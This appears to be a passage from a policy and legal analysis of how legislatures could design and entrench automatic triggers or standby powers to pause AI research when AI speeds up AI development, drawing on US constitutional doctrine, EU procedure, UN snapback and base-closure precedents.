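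A government could agree by contract to compensate an AI developer that held back a training run if the government later failed to restrain the developer's rivals. In the earlier invented example, a government that breaks its promise of restraint reduces the total loss by 30, so damages would deter it only if it cared more about paying them than about that reduction. The savings institutions waited seven years for the Supreme Court to confirm that the government was liable, and a politician deciding whether to end a pause this month may not worry much about damages that come so late. Contracts could also discourage restraint, because a government that had promised a data centre's owner years of uninterrupted operation might have to pay for imposing a pause.

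A treaty binds the United States towards other countries, but Congress can override it in domestic law. In October 1888 Congress barred Chinese labourers from returning to the United States, even those with certificates guaranteeing their return. Chae Chan Ping was already at sea with one. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion the following year, although it conflicted with treaties with China, because "the last expression of the sovereign will must control".

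Many treaties also allow withdrawal after a notice period. The United States left its 1987 treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, six months after giving notice. An AI treaty would have the advantage of giving someone outside the country a reason to punish a breach. If the United States stopped restraining its companies, China could respond by doing the same.

A programme can also survive because its beneficiaries defend it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish this political entrenchment from formal legal barriers. Congress could cut Social Security pensions with an ordinary statute, but the politicians who did it would risk losing the votes of tens of millions of pensioners.

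In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asks why some American reforms lasted and others did not. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for a simpler income tax with two main rates, but it created no group with a strong reason to defend this bargain. By 1993 there were five rates, and Congress kept adding tax breaks. Airline deregulation in 1978 lasted because it changed the industry. Some airlines that had depended on the old rules went bankrupt, and others built businesses that depended on the new rules.

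An AI trigger would have few defenders of this kind, because it gives nobody much to defend until it has operated. Even if it prevented a disaster, the people it saved would not know. Firms that sell audits would still want to keep an audit requirement, and developers that had already paid to comply might want their rivals to pay too.

### Two AI laws that changed before they applied

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, aimed mainly at systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, called a special session in August 2025 because he was worried about its costs. According to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025), legislators could not agree on amendments and instead postponed the law to 30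 June 2026.

Colorado's legislature then replaced the law before it took effect. Deliberations on the new bill began on 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The legislature passed it on 12 May, and Governor Polis signed it two days later. The new law requires companies to disclose more about automated decisions, but IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that it drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments.

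Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay even the weaker law, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. LawFuel reports that a court stay on enforcing the original law also covers the new one until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. State laws also rank below federal law, so Congress could displace Colorado's statute without any vote in Colorado, and the Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws.

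The European Union also postponed some AI rules shortly before their deadline. Under the AI Act, duties for providers of many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, so there was a practical reason to wait.

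Neither case involved a new majority undoing its opponents' work. Polis signed the original Colorado law, its postponement and its replacement. Legislators passed each law when its costs were two years away and reconsidered it when companies were about to start paying them. They may have been right to reconsider, but an AI trigger would face the same pressure, probably as its indicator approached the threshold.

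### How fast Congress could undo an AI trigger

For a federal statute that prescribed a pause in AI research, the available locks compare roughly as follows:

| Lock | What undoes it | How fast | What undoing it costs the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary statute | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature | Days, if they agree | Public blame |
| The Senate's 60-vote threshold | A vote to change how the rule works, or a budget bill that removes the fines | Days for the vote, longer for a budget bill | A majority that abolishes it lacks its protection when next in opposition |
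| Contracts with developers | A new statute or a refusal to perform | At once | Damages, perhaps years later |
| A treaty with China | A conflicting statute or notice of withdrawal | At once at home; often six months or more abroad | China may end its own restraint |
| A constitutional amendment | Another amendment | Months at least | The effort of winning over 38 states |

The statute and the Senate threshold are the only locks supporters could put in place soon. When the parties disagree, both are stronger than they appear in the table. While the threshold stands, a party with fewer than 60 Senate seats normally cannot pass or repeal a trigger alone. Disagreement between the parties also kept the sequester of 2013 in force. But if both parties came to regard a pause as too expensive, they could end it within a week.

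Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay before new rules take effect would not stop a later Congress from passing a repeal with immediate effect and ignoring the earlier law that required a delay. Congress could also leave the trigger in force but cut the certifier's budget. Posner and Vermeule concede that legislatures may try to get around even an entrenched law in similar ways, such as by telling the park police to concentrate on litter.

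Once developers have planned for a pause, as in the cheaper case of the invented example, the government has little reason to repeal the trigger. The risk of repeal is greatest before they have adapted, which is when Colorado and the EU changed their laws. A legislature could shorten this period by making some duties start at once. If companies had to report their use of automated research from the first month, they would have some reason to take the rest of the law seriously.

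The lock might not have to last long either. At the pace Chan and colleagues calculate, a six-month delay before repeal would cover the first doubling of software quality and part of the second. Of the available locks, a treaty's notice period comes closest to providing such a delay, though Congress or a president willing to break the treaty could ignore it.

### Binding voters who have not yet voted

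Even if a legislature found a way to bind its successors, voters who had no part in the decision might reasonably object. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, recounts Madison's reply that people who leave an old law in place have tacitly agreed to it. But this reply supports only laws that people can repeal. If a simple majority wants to end a pause but cannot, the fact that the pause is still in force doesn't show that voters consent to it.

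Posner and Vermeule reply that the present always shapes the future, and that a reckless majority could do as much damage by giving away public money or abolishing the army. A legislature also binds future voters if it does nothing about AI, because no later vote can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copies, whereas a pause can end. This is a good argument for a short lock that keeps both options open, but a much weaker one for a long lock, because no later vote can bring back people who die while a treatment is delayed.

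A law entrenched for a long time is also more likely to outlast the facts behind it. Gilbert argues that when changing a law takes great effort regardless of the size of the change, only a major change to an outdated law is worth making, but that entrenchment tends to allow only minor ones. For example, a supermajority might agree to raise a compute threshold when it would be better to stop using compute as the indicator.

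Entrenchment could also hurt those who want restraint. If a narrow majority in Congress could entrench a pause, a different narrow majority could entrench a ban on pauses, and AI companies would have good reason to lobby for that ban. One of Sterk's main objections to entrenchment is that special interests could use it. Posner and Vermeule answer that lobbyists would pay once for an entrenched law instead of paying repeatedly to defend an ordinary one. That may limit spending on lobbying, but it does not help the public if the companies win.

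Rappaport and McGinnis would generally consider an entrenched law desirable only if passing it required the same supermajority as repealing it. The Senate already works much like this, since a trigger would normally need 60 votes to pass and 60 to repeal. Its supporters would have to win over some senators from the other party, probably by accepting a weaker response, but those senators would then have some reason to defend the law later.

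## American constitutional limits on triggers and standby powers

Congress can repeal an AI trigger whenever it has the votes, but the US Constitution limits how it can design one. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress may not hand that power over without a principle to guide its use. Other rules limit who may activate a measure and how Congress may cancel it. A drafting mistake could lead a court to suspend the response in the middle of an acceleration.

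### Laws that wait for a fact

An automatic trigger is an example of *contingent legislation*, in which Congress decides in advance what will happen and an official determines when the triggering condition has been met. The Supreme Court approved such legislation in 1813, in a case about the cargo of the ship *Aurora*.

Britain and France were at war and both seizing neutral American ships, so Congress banned imports from both in 1809. Quimbee's *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* recounts that the ban expired on 1 May 1810 and that Congress passed a new law the same day. If either country stopped interfering with American trade, the president was to proclaim it, and the ban would then return against the other country unless it also stopped within three months. President Madison proclaimed in November that France had changed its policy. Britain did not, and officials seized the *Aurora*'s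 British cargo.

The owner argued that Congress had given a president's proclamation the force of law. The Court saw no reason why Congress should not revive its own law conditionally.

Madison was probably wrong about the fact. Napoleon's foreign minister had promised in a letter to lift the French restrictions, but France went on seizing American ships. The Court upheld the law without examining whether Madison was right. A trigger can therefore be lawful even when it is set off by false information. This is a particular danger for AI because whoever certifies that the condition has been met would depend on the companies' own figures.

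Later laws gave presidents more discretion. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee and a few other goods free of duty. It required the president to end this exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and it listed the duties that would then apply. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court described him as an agent who merely ascertained an event. But deciding that a foreign tariff is unreasonable takes far more judgement than confirming that an event has occurred, and two justices objected for that reason.

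In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court let a president determine the size of the response as well. A 1922 law required him to adjust import duties, by up to half, to equalise production costs at home and abroad. President Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has used that test ever since. A limit on computing power for AI research that tightened as research sped up would work much the same way.

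In 1933, Congress let President Roosevelt ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped in excess of state quotas. The law specified the response clearly, but it did not say when he should impose the ban or require him to find any fact first. The Supreme Court struck down the power for this reason in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). A standby power over AI could have the same defect if Congress described the pause in detail but did not say what would justify it.

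### How much guidance Congress must give

The Court struck down a second delegation later in 1935. It has not struck down another statute on this ground since, according to the Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* says the long list of failed challenges suggests that the doctrine applies only to very sweeping powers granted without any standard.

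Some justices would like a stricter test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general decide whether about half a million people convicted of sex offences before 2006 had to register. In a dissent joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for abandoning the intelligible principle test because it let Congress give away choices it should make itself.

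Even Gorsuch accepted contingent legislation, in which Congress writes a rule for private conduct and makes its application depend on facts that the executive finds, as in the *Aurora* case. He thought the law should specify which facts count and how to measure them, and that Congress should make the policy choices. A trigger with a numerical threshold and a fixed response could pass this test. The attorney general's power in *Gundy* failed it because the statute let him apply the registration rules to all earlier offenders, some of them or none.

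The stricter test failed again in 2025. Federal law requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress did not cap the total, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must decide how much is enough. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld the arrangement because Congress had made clear "the general policy" and the limits of the FCC's authority. Ballotpedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* lists Gorsuch, Thomas and Samuel Alito as the dissenters. Roberts joined the majority this time, so the stricter test was two votes short of a majority.

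The majority also said that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole national economy. A power to halt AI research at the largest companies might qualify, given how much those companies invest and how many businesses use their models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that nothing in the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a delegation.

### When vague words are not enough

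Even when the nondelegation doctrine allows Congress to give a power away, a court applying the *major questions doctrine* considers whether Congress has done so. An official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs more than a vague phrase in a statute.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it force a nationwide shift away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that the education secretary could not use his power to "waive or modify" student loan rules during an emergency to cancel $430 billion of debt.

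President Trump's tariffs raised the same issue. IEEPA, the 1977 law he relied on, lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that this does not include a power to impose tariffs. They disagreed about why, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps:

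| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Such an extraordinary power needs clear authorisation from Congress |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | An ordinary reading of "regulate" does not include taxing |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The text is clear enough, and the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs |

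The government had asked for an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that they exist to deal with events nobody foresaw. Roberts refused, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years.

Only three justices signed that part of the opinion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh therefore counted six who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, three because they reject it altogether and three because they would make an exception. He considers the question at least open. An administration using existing laws against AI research could argue that a case concerned foreign affairs if it used export controls to keep foreign researchers away from a model. That argument would be much weaker if it used the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power from an American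 company that research stopped. A court would probably notice that nobody had used the Act this way since it passed in 1950.

A new AI statute can avoid the problem by describing the power plainly. Gorsuch wrote that Congress need not use any particular word, and that "tax on imported goods" would have served as well as "tariff". Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagrees with him about how explicit Congress must be and would also accept less obvious clues. A careful drafter would describe the power explicitly enough to satisfy Gorsuch.

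An unlawful order may stay in effect even after challengers win in the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided.

### Who may pull the trigger

The deficit law of 1985 shows that a trigger can fail if Congress chooses the wrong official to certify it. The law had the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, determine the size of the automatic spending cuts. Congress could remove him by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency, though it had never removed a comptroller general. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The comptroller general's role counted as carrying out the law because he had to interpret the act and estimate economic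 growth as well as do arithmetic.

A lower court had already decided that the automatic cuts were an acceptable delegation, so the cuts failed only because of who certified them. The drafters had included a fallback under which Congress itself would vote on the cuts if a court struck down the comptroller general's role. This saved part of the scheme, but the trigger was no longer automatic because it needed a new vote.

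Congress therefore could not let its own audit office, or a commission of its members, trigger an AI pause. Either body could publish warnings, but an executive official would have to make the finding that legally triggers the pause. After the June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the president could probably dismiss that official at will.

Congress also cannot keep a veto for itself. In the 1970s an immigration judge let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, and the House voted to deport him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), because a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, which both chambers have to pass and send to the president to sign or veto.

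Because of INS v. Chadha, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to end a national emergency that the president wants to continue. The original emergencies law let the two chambers end one without him, but Congress had to change it after the ruling. For AI, an expiry date is a much stronger check. If an order lapses after 60 days, a president who wants to continue it has to persuade both chambers, and either can block him by doing nothing. Congress can also require a waiting period before an order takes effect, so that it has time to pass a law against it.

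A trigger that relied on an outside evaluator such as METR would also raise the problem of giving government power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry, objecting strongly to giving private companies power over their competitors. But private bodies can assist the government. The FCC relies on a private company to run its telephone fund and help calculate what each contributor owes. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025) reports that the Court found no unlawful transfer of power to that company, because the FCC had kept the final say.

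METR could therefore measure the pace of research, as long as an official could reject its figure. But if the official can do so for any reason, the trigger is no longer automatic and has become a standby power. A company could argue that a private body has imposed the pause if the official must accept whatever METR reports. Congress could allow the official to reject the figure only for a specific error, explained in public. That would probably keep enough control in government hands, but the Court has not decided such a case.

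Using a developer's own index is riskier still. If an industry-wide pause began when Anthropic reported that Claude led half of its AI research, Anthropic could choose when to stop its rivals, perhaps just after finishing a large training run. The constitutional objection would be weaker if each company's figures could restrict only that company. A law should also name a particular version of an index. If it adopted METR's time horizon "as updated", METR would change the law each time it changed its tasks.

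### Two clauses, drafted badly and then better

These problems are easy to create in a few words, as in this invented trigger:

> When an evaluator chosen by the AI industry reports that AI research has become dangerously fast, developers must suspend large training runs until either chamber of Congress votes to end the suspension.

An equally careless standby power might read:

> In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce may regulate AI research in the public interest.

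The trigger would probably fail in court. The standby power might survive a nondelegation challenge, since the Supreme Court accepted "public interest" as a standard for broadcasting licences in 1943. But a company that received an order to stop its research would argue that a power to "regulate" research does not clearly include a power to halt it. The weak words and some possible replacements are:

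| Weak words | What is wrong with them | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "an evaluator chosen by the AI industry reports" | Private companies decide when the law restrains their competitors | The secretary makes the finding and may use an evaluator's measurements |
| "dangerously fast" | The evaluator makes the policy choice | A numerical threshold and a method of measurement |
| "large training runs" | Nobody knows which runs the law forbids | Runs above a stated number of operations |
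| "until either chamber of Congress votes" | One chamber cannot change legal rights by itself | A fixed end date |
| "In an emergency" | The secretary need not find any particular fact | A published finding on stated facts |
| "regulate AI research in the public interest" | The words do not clearly authorise a halt | An express power to stop named activities |

A better trigger might say:

> (a) Every three months, the Secretary of Commerce must use the method in Schedule 1 to calculate how many times faster each covered developer's research is progressing than it would without AI systems. The Secretary may use an outside evaluator's measurements but must correct any errors in them.
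>
> (b) If the estimate's entire 90% range is above 2, the Secretary must publish that finding within seven days.
>
> (c) For 60 days after publication, the developer may not begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

And a better standby power:

> (a) The Secretary of Commerce may order a covered developer to stop using AI systems to develop other AI systems, even if this halts the developer's research. (b) The Secretary must first publish a finding, with evidence, that AI systems have at least doubled the pace of the developer's research and that the developer's safeguards have failed a test in Schedule 2. (c) An order ends after 30 days. The Secretary may renew it once, on a new finding.

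Both clauses now state what the government may do and when. Neither gives the decision to a private body, an officer of Congress or a single chamber. The words "even if this halts the developer's research" address the major questions doctrine by showing that Congress knew how large a power it was granting.

METR's estimate for Anthropic would not set off the trigger, because its range starts below 2. It might satisfy the first half of the finding needed to use the standby power, but the secretary would also need evidence of a failed safety test.

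Schedule 1 is the weakest part of the trigger, because there is no accepted method yet for estimating how fast research would proceed without AI. Congress could leave the choice of method to the secretary, and courts applying the present test would probably treat that choice as a detail. Under Gorsuch's test, a company could object that whoever chooses the method also chooses the result. Coolidge also had to rely on estimates, but he was estimating actual foreign production costs, whereas the pace of research without AI is hypothetical.

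Both clauses should also give the company a prompt hearing, because the Constitution generally entitles it to contest findings about its own conduct. In urgent cases, the hearing can come after the restriction starts.

Enforcing the secretary's duty to publish would be harder. A court can order an official to perform such a definite duty, but only someone with a concrete injury can sue. A citizen who fears an AI disaster probably does not qualify, because the risk is much the same for everyone. The company facing the pause would have no reason to sue, since it would benefit if the secretary missed the deadline. A reluctant administration might therefore ignore a constitutional trigger without having to defend itself in court.

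### Precision matters more than automation

American law arguably favours automatic triggers over broad standby powers. The Supreme Court has accepted contingent legislation for more than two centuries, and such legislation would survive even the test that Justice Gorsuch proposed. To enact a trigger, Congress must also write the response into the statute, which answers most objections under the major questions doctrine.

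Thomas's dissent in the tariff case adds some support for the view that a trigger is more likely to be upheld if Congress writes its rules itself. He wrote that Congress cannot delegate the power to make rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property, even in a clearly worded statute, although he would allow broad delegation over foreign trade. On that view, Congress could give a president wide control over AI exports but could not let a secretary write the rules for halting domestic research.

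Gorsuch gave another reason for caution about broad powers. A president can veto any bill that would take such a power back, so Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to recover what it granted by simple majority. A trigger that applies a fixed measure for 60 days gives him much less power to protect with a veto.

The contrary view is that courts care about precision, and that a standby power can be as precise as a trigger. Roberts compared IEEPA unfavourably with older, carefully drafted tariff laws, which he treated as examples of how Congress delegates properly. One of them caps an import surcharge at 15% and limits it to 150 days, and others require investigations and public hearings first. These laws are closer to standby powers than to automatic triggers, because they leave a president or trade official to judge whether action is needed.

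An automatic trigger can be easier to challenge in court than a standby power, because so much depends on a single finding. If a court disqualifies the official who makes that finding, as the Supreme Court did in Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the whole mechanism stops. If a court strikes down an order issued under a standby power, the secretary can issue a new one based on different evidence or reasoning.

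Under present law, the redrafted standby power would probably be about as safe in court as the redrafted trigger, and both would be much safer than the vague versions. The trigger's main legal advantage is that it would be more likely to survive if the Supreme Court adopted a stricter test. The Constitution gives a legislature little reason to choose a trigger, so one that prefers a trigger would do better to justify it by the need for commitment.

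### Europe allows the veto that America forbids

The European Union's treaties allow a law to authorise the European Commission to adopt *delegated acts*, which are rules of general application that supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of the law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on guarding sea borders because they involved political choices that only the legislature could make, so the restriction to non-essential parts has had more effect in recent decades than its American equivalent.

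Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act as technology develops, without a new law. But either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power altogether. The power to block a change is close to the veto that the Supreme Court struck down in Chadha's case, and it gives European legislators a control over delegated power that Congress lacks.

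The procedure is better suited to a threshold that needs regular adjustment than to an emergency, because the objection period can last six months. Delegated acts also have to be general, so the Commission could not use one to order a single company to stop its research and would need its separate enforcement powers under the AI Act to do so.

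## Designs that combine automatic steps with judgement

Some laws make certain steps automatic and leave others to judgement. They try to avoid relying entirely on a trigger whose indicator may be wrong, or on a standby power whose holder may prefer to wait. The results depend mostly on which steps the drafters made automatic and on what happens if nobody acts.

### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes

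In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to do so. The Security Council therefore allowed any of the six to notify it of "significant non-performance" by Iran, after which the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). This reversed default became known as *snapback*. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions because restoring them required no vote.

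Britain, France and Germany sent their notifications on 28 August 2025. South Korea, the Council's president for September, put forward the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). On 19 September it received four of the nine votes it needed (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September over the objections of these two permanent members, which had voted for the mechanism ten years earlier.

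But nothing obliged any government to start the process. France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, yet the three European governments waited until seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They had offered to extend that deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, according to Security Council Report (2025). Each of the three could be blamed for not acting until they started the process in August. After that, the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing, so any government that voted to restore relief would have been blamed for it.

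An earlier attempt to use snapback, by the United States in August 2020, failed. The United States had left the agreement in 2018 but argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution still named it as a participant. Other participants and the Council's president disagreed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the UN secretary-general took no action because of the uncertainty. The sanctions stayed off after the 30 days passed because the resolution did not specify who would settle such a dispute.

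Governments can also evade snapback by denying that it happened. In 2025, Russia claimed that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and declared that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Each country enforces UN sanctions itself, so a country that considers them void has little reason to enforce them.

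An American AI law could copy the design by starting a pause 30 days after a certified finding unless Congress enacted a bill to stop it. A president who supported the pause could veto the bill, while one who opposed the pause could sign the bill, or dismiss the certifier before there was a finding.

### Military bases on a single list

Members of Congress find it hard to vote for closing a military base in their own district. In 1977 Congress required such long studies before any large closure that the Defense Department could no longer close major bases by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes the process Congress created in 1988 to get around its members' reluctance. The defence secretary proposes a list of closures, and an independent commission can change it. The president accepts the whole list or sends it back. If he accepts it,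 the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the entire list by law within 45 days.

Because Congress could not amend the list, members could not trade votes to save each other's bases. Members whose districts had avoided closures had good reason to leave the list alone, while those who had lost a base could vote against it and blame the commission. According to Davis (2005), in *"Fast Track" Congressional Consideration of Recommendations of the Base Realignment and Closure*, the House defeated an attempt to reject the first list by 381 to 43, and later attempts in both chambers also failed by wide margins. Opponents of the 2005 list did better but lost by 324 to 85.

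All five lists got through Congress and took effect, but the design did not ensure that they were good decisions. On average, each list cut the department's infrastructure by about 5%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). The lists cost about $64.5 billion to carry out, some 50% more than expected, and auditors doubt the department's figure of $12 billion in annual savings.

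Politicians found two ways to resist. In 1995, a year before seeking re-election, President Clinton accepted a list that closed large air force depots in California and Texas, but announced that contractors would keep much of the work on the same sites. Congress can decline to start a new round, and it refused every request the department made in its budgets for 2013 to 2018. A president can also end a round by not sending the list to Congress, so the default protects only the last step.

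For AI, a commission could put limits on several companies into one package, which would stop each company from lobbying for its own exemption. Political support might be harder to win, though, because most districts lost nothing when a distant base closed, whereas a pause in AI research could affect customers and investors everywhere. A commission usually deliberates for four months and Congress then has 45 days, which together is longer than the first doubling of software quality takes in Chan and colleagues' calculation. It would be more useful to write the package in advance and let Congress reject it then, so that it could take effect without a further vote when an indicator crossed its threshold.

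### Deadlines for officials and legislators

A law can also require an official to decide by a certain date, or to publish reasons for not acting. This shows who is to blame for a delay, but officials can easily ignore a deadline if missing it has no consequence. Under a 2016 human rights law, the leaders of certain Senate committees can ask the president whether a particular foreigner is responsible for serious abuses, and he has 120 days to answer. Senators used this procedure after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. The administration sanctioned 17 Saudis, but when the deadline came in February 2019 it would not say whether the crown prince was responsible. It claimed the president could decline such requests.

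Publishing reasons can become a routine too. When someone petitions the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species, the agency has a year to decide whether the species qualifies. Since 1982 it has been able to answer that protection is "warranted but precluded" by more urgent work, and to repeat that answer every year. About 250 species were waiting in 2011, when the agency agreed to a timetable to settle lawsuits by environmental groups. The deadlines had some force because the law lets citizens sue over them. An AI law would need a similar provision, though the limits on who can sue in federal court would still apply.

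Congress can also set deadlines for itself, and the base-closure law is an unusually complete example. Any member can introduce a resolution to reject the list, using wording the law prescribes. If the armed services committee has not reported one within 20 days, the resolution goes to the floor anyway. Debate lasts at most two hours, and nobody can offer amendments. Davis thinks it is "virtually impossible" to avoid a final vote once a chamber has taken up the resolution.

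Either chamber can still change this procedure whenever it likes. In 1989 the House twice postponed consideration of a base-closure resolution, though it eventually voted. In March 2025 the House majority went further to protect President Trump's early tariffs. The National Emergencies Act lets members force a vote on ending an emergency after a committee has had 15 calendar days to consider it. The House adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count toward the 15. The Senate had no such rule and voted in April to end the emergency over Canada, but the House did not take up the resolution. Forced votes therefore work poorly against a majority willing to change the procedure, though they work well against members who want to avoid attention.

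### Emergency powers that need growing support

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a different kind of limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He expected more terrorist attacks like those of September 2001, and feared that each would leave the government with permanent new powers. Under his scheme, the president could declare an emergency after a major attack but would need Congress to approve it within a week or two. A simple majority could authorise the emergency for two months. The first two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

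The design is meant to let people who disagree about an emergency at the start agree to try the powers, because the minority needed to end them gets smaller over time. Anyone who wants to keep the powers has to win new supporters every two months. The emergency ends unless it is extended, so if a disaster followed, the minority that refused to extend it would be partly to blame.

David Cole objected in the same year that Ackerman's proposal would let the government detain people it had no reason to suspect, and that Ackerman trusted legislators too much and courts too little. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that anyone could keep an emergency regime separate from ordinary law.

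No country has tested the full scheme, but South Africa and France provide some relevant experience. South Africa's constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to approve any extension of a state of emergency after the first. During Covid, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister renew the measures each month without a vote, and they lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. France, which requires only a simple majority, extended the emergency it declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times. Eight months in, just after a lorry attack in Nice, the National Assembly voted for an extension by 489 to 26, easily enough to meet Ackerman's 80% threshold. Requiring a larger majority for each extension seems likely to end emergencies that people have stopped worrying about, but not to restrain a legislature that has just been frightened.

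For AI, the scheme would limit overreaction better than it would guarantee restraint. After six months, 21 of the 100 US senators could end a pause even if the danger had grown, but supporters of the pause might stop them by removing the higher thresholds through an ordinary law, which would need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Mixed designs in current AI proposals

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines several of these ideas. It proposes letting senior federal officials immediately halt development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would still lapse after a fixed period without a ruling. The government would have to show the court substantial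 evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could therefore act quickly, but could not halt a company's work for months on weak evidence.

Acceleration by itself might not meet that standard, but another part of the blueprint could cover it. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks that cover automated AI R&D and state the thresholds at which they must respond. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks, including conditions for stopping. If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI thinks development or deployment should halt until they settled the dispute. Stopping would then be the default when delaying a response is most tempting. Companies would also report on their automated research every quarter, and report any material change within four business days, so the government might learn of an acceleration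 much sooner than from a study like METR's.

The companies would still write the first draft of their own thresholds and probably propose high ones. The whole law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a company that could not get it repealed might only have to block the renewal.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan congressional commission of public and private members to define solutions quickly. Her precedents include the September 11 commission, which had no power to put its proposals into effect. Congress adopted many of them about five months after the commission's report, which would be fast for most subjects but slow for an AI acceleration already under way.

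Several senators would prefer a committee. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a select committee that would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the work of existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal after the midterm elections (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee of both chambers specifically because of the danger of automated AI R&D.

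A congressional committee could not order a pause, since only Congress as a whole can change anyone's legal rights. It could act quickly only if its bills went straight to a vote, as base-closure resolutions do. Congress gave that advantage to the deficit committee of 2011, but the committee still failed. Germany's constitution goes further. Since 1968 it has allowed a committee of 48 members from both chambers to act as parliament if the country is under attack and parliament cannot meet. The committee has never had to do so.

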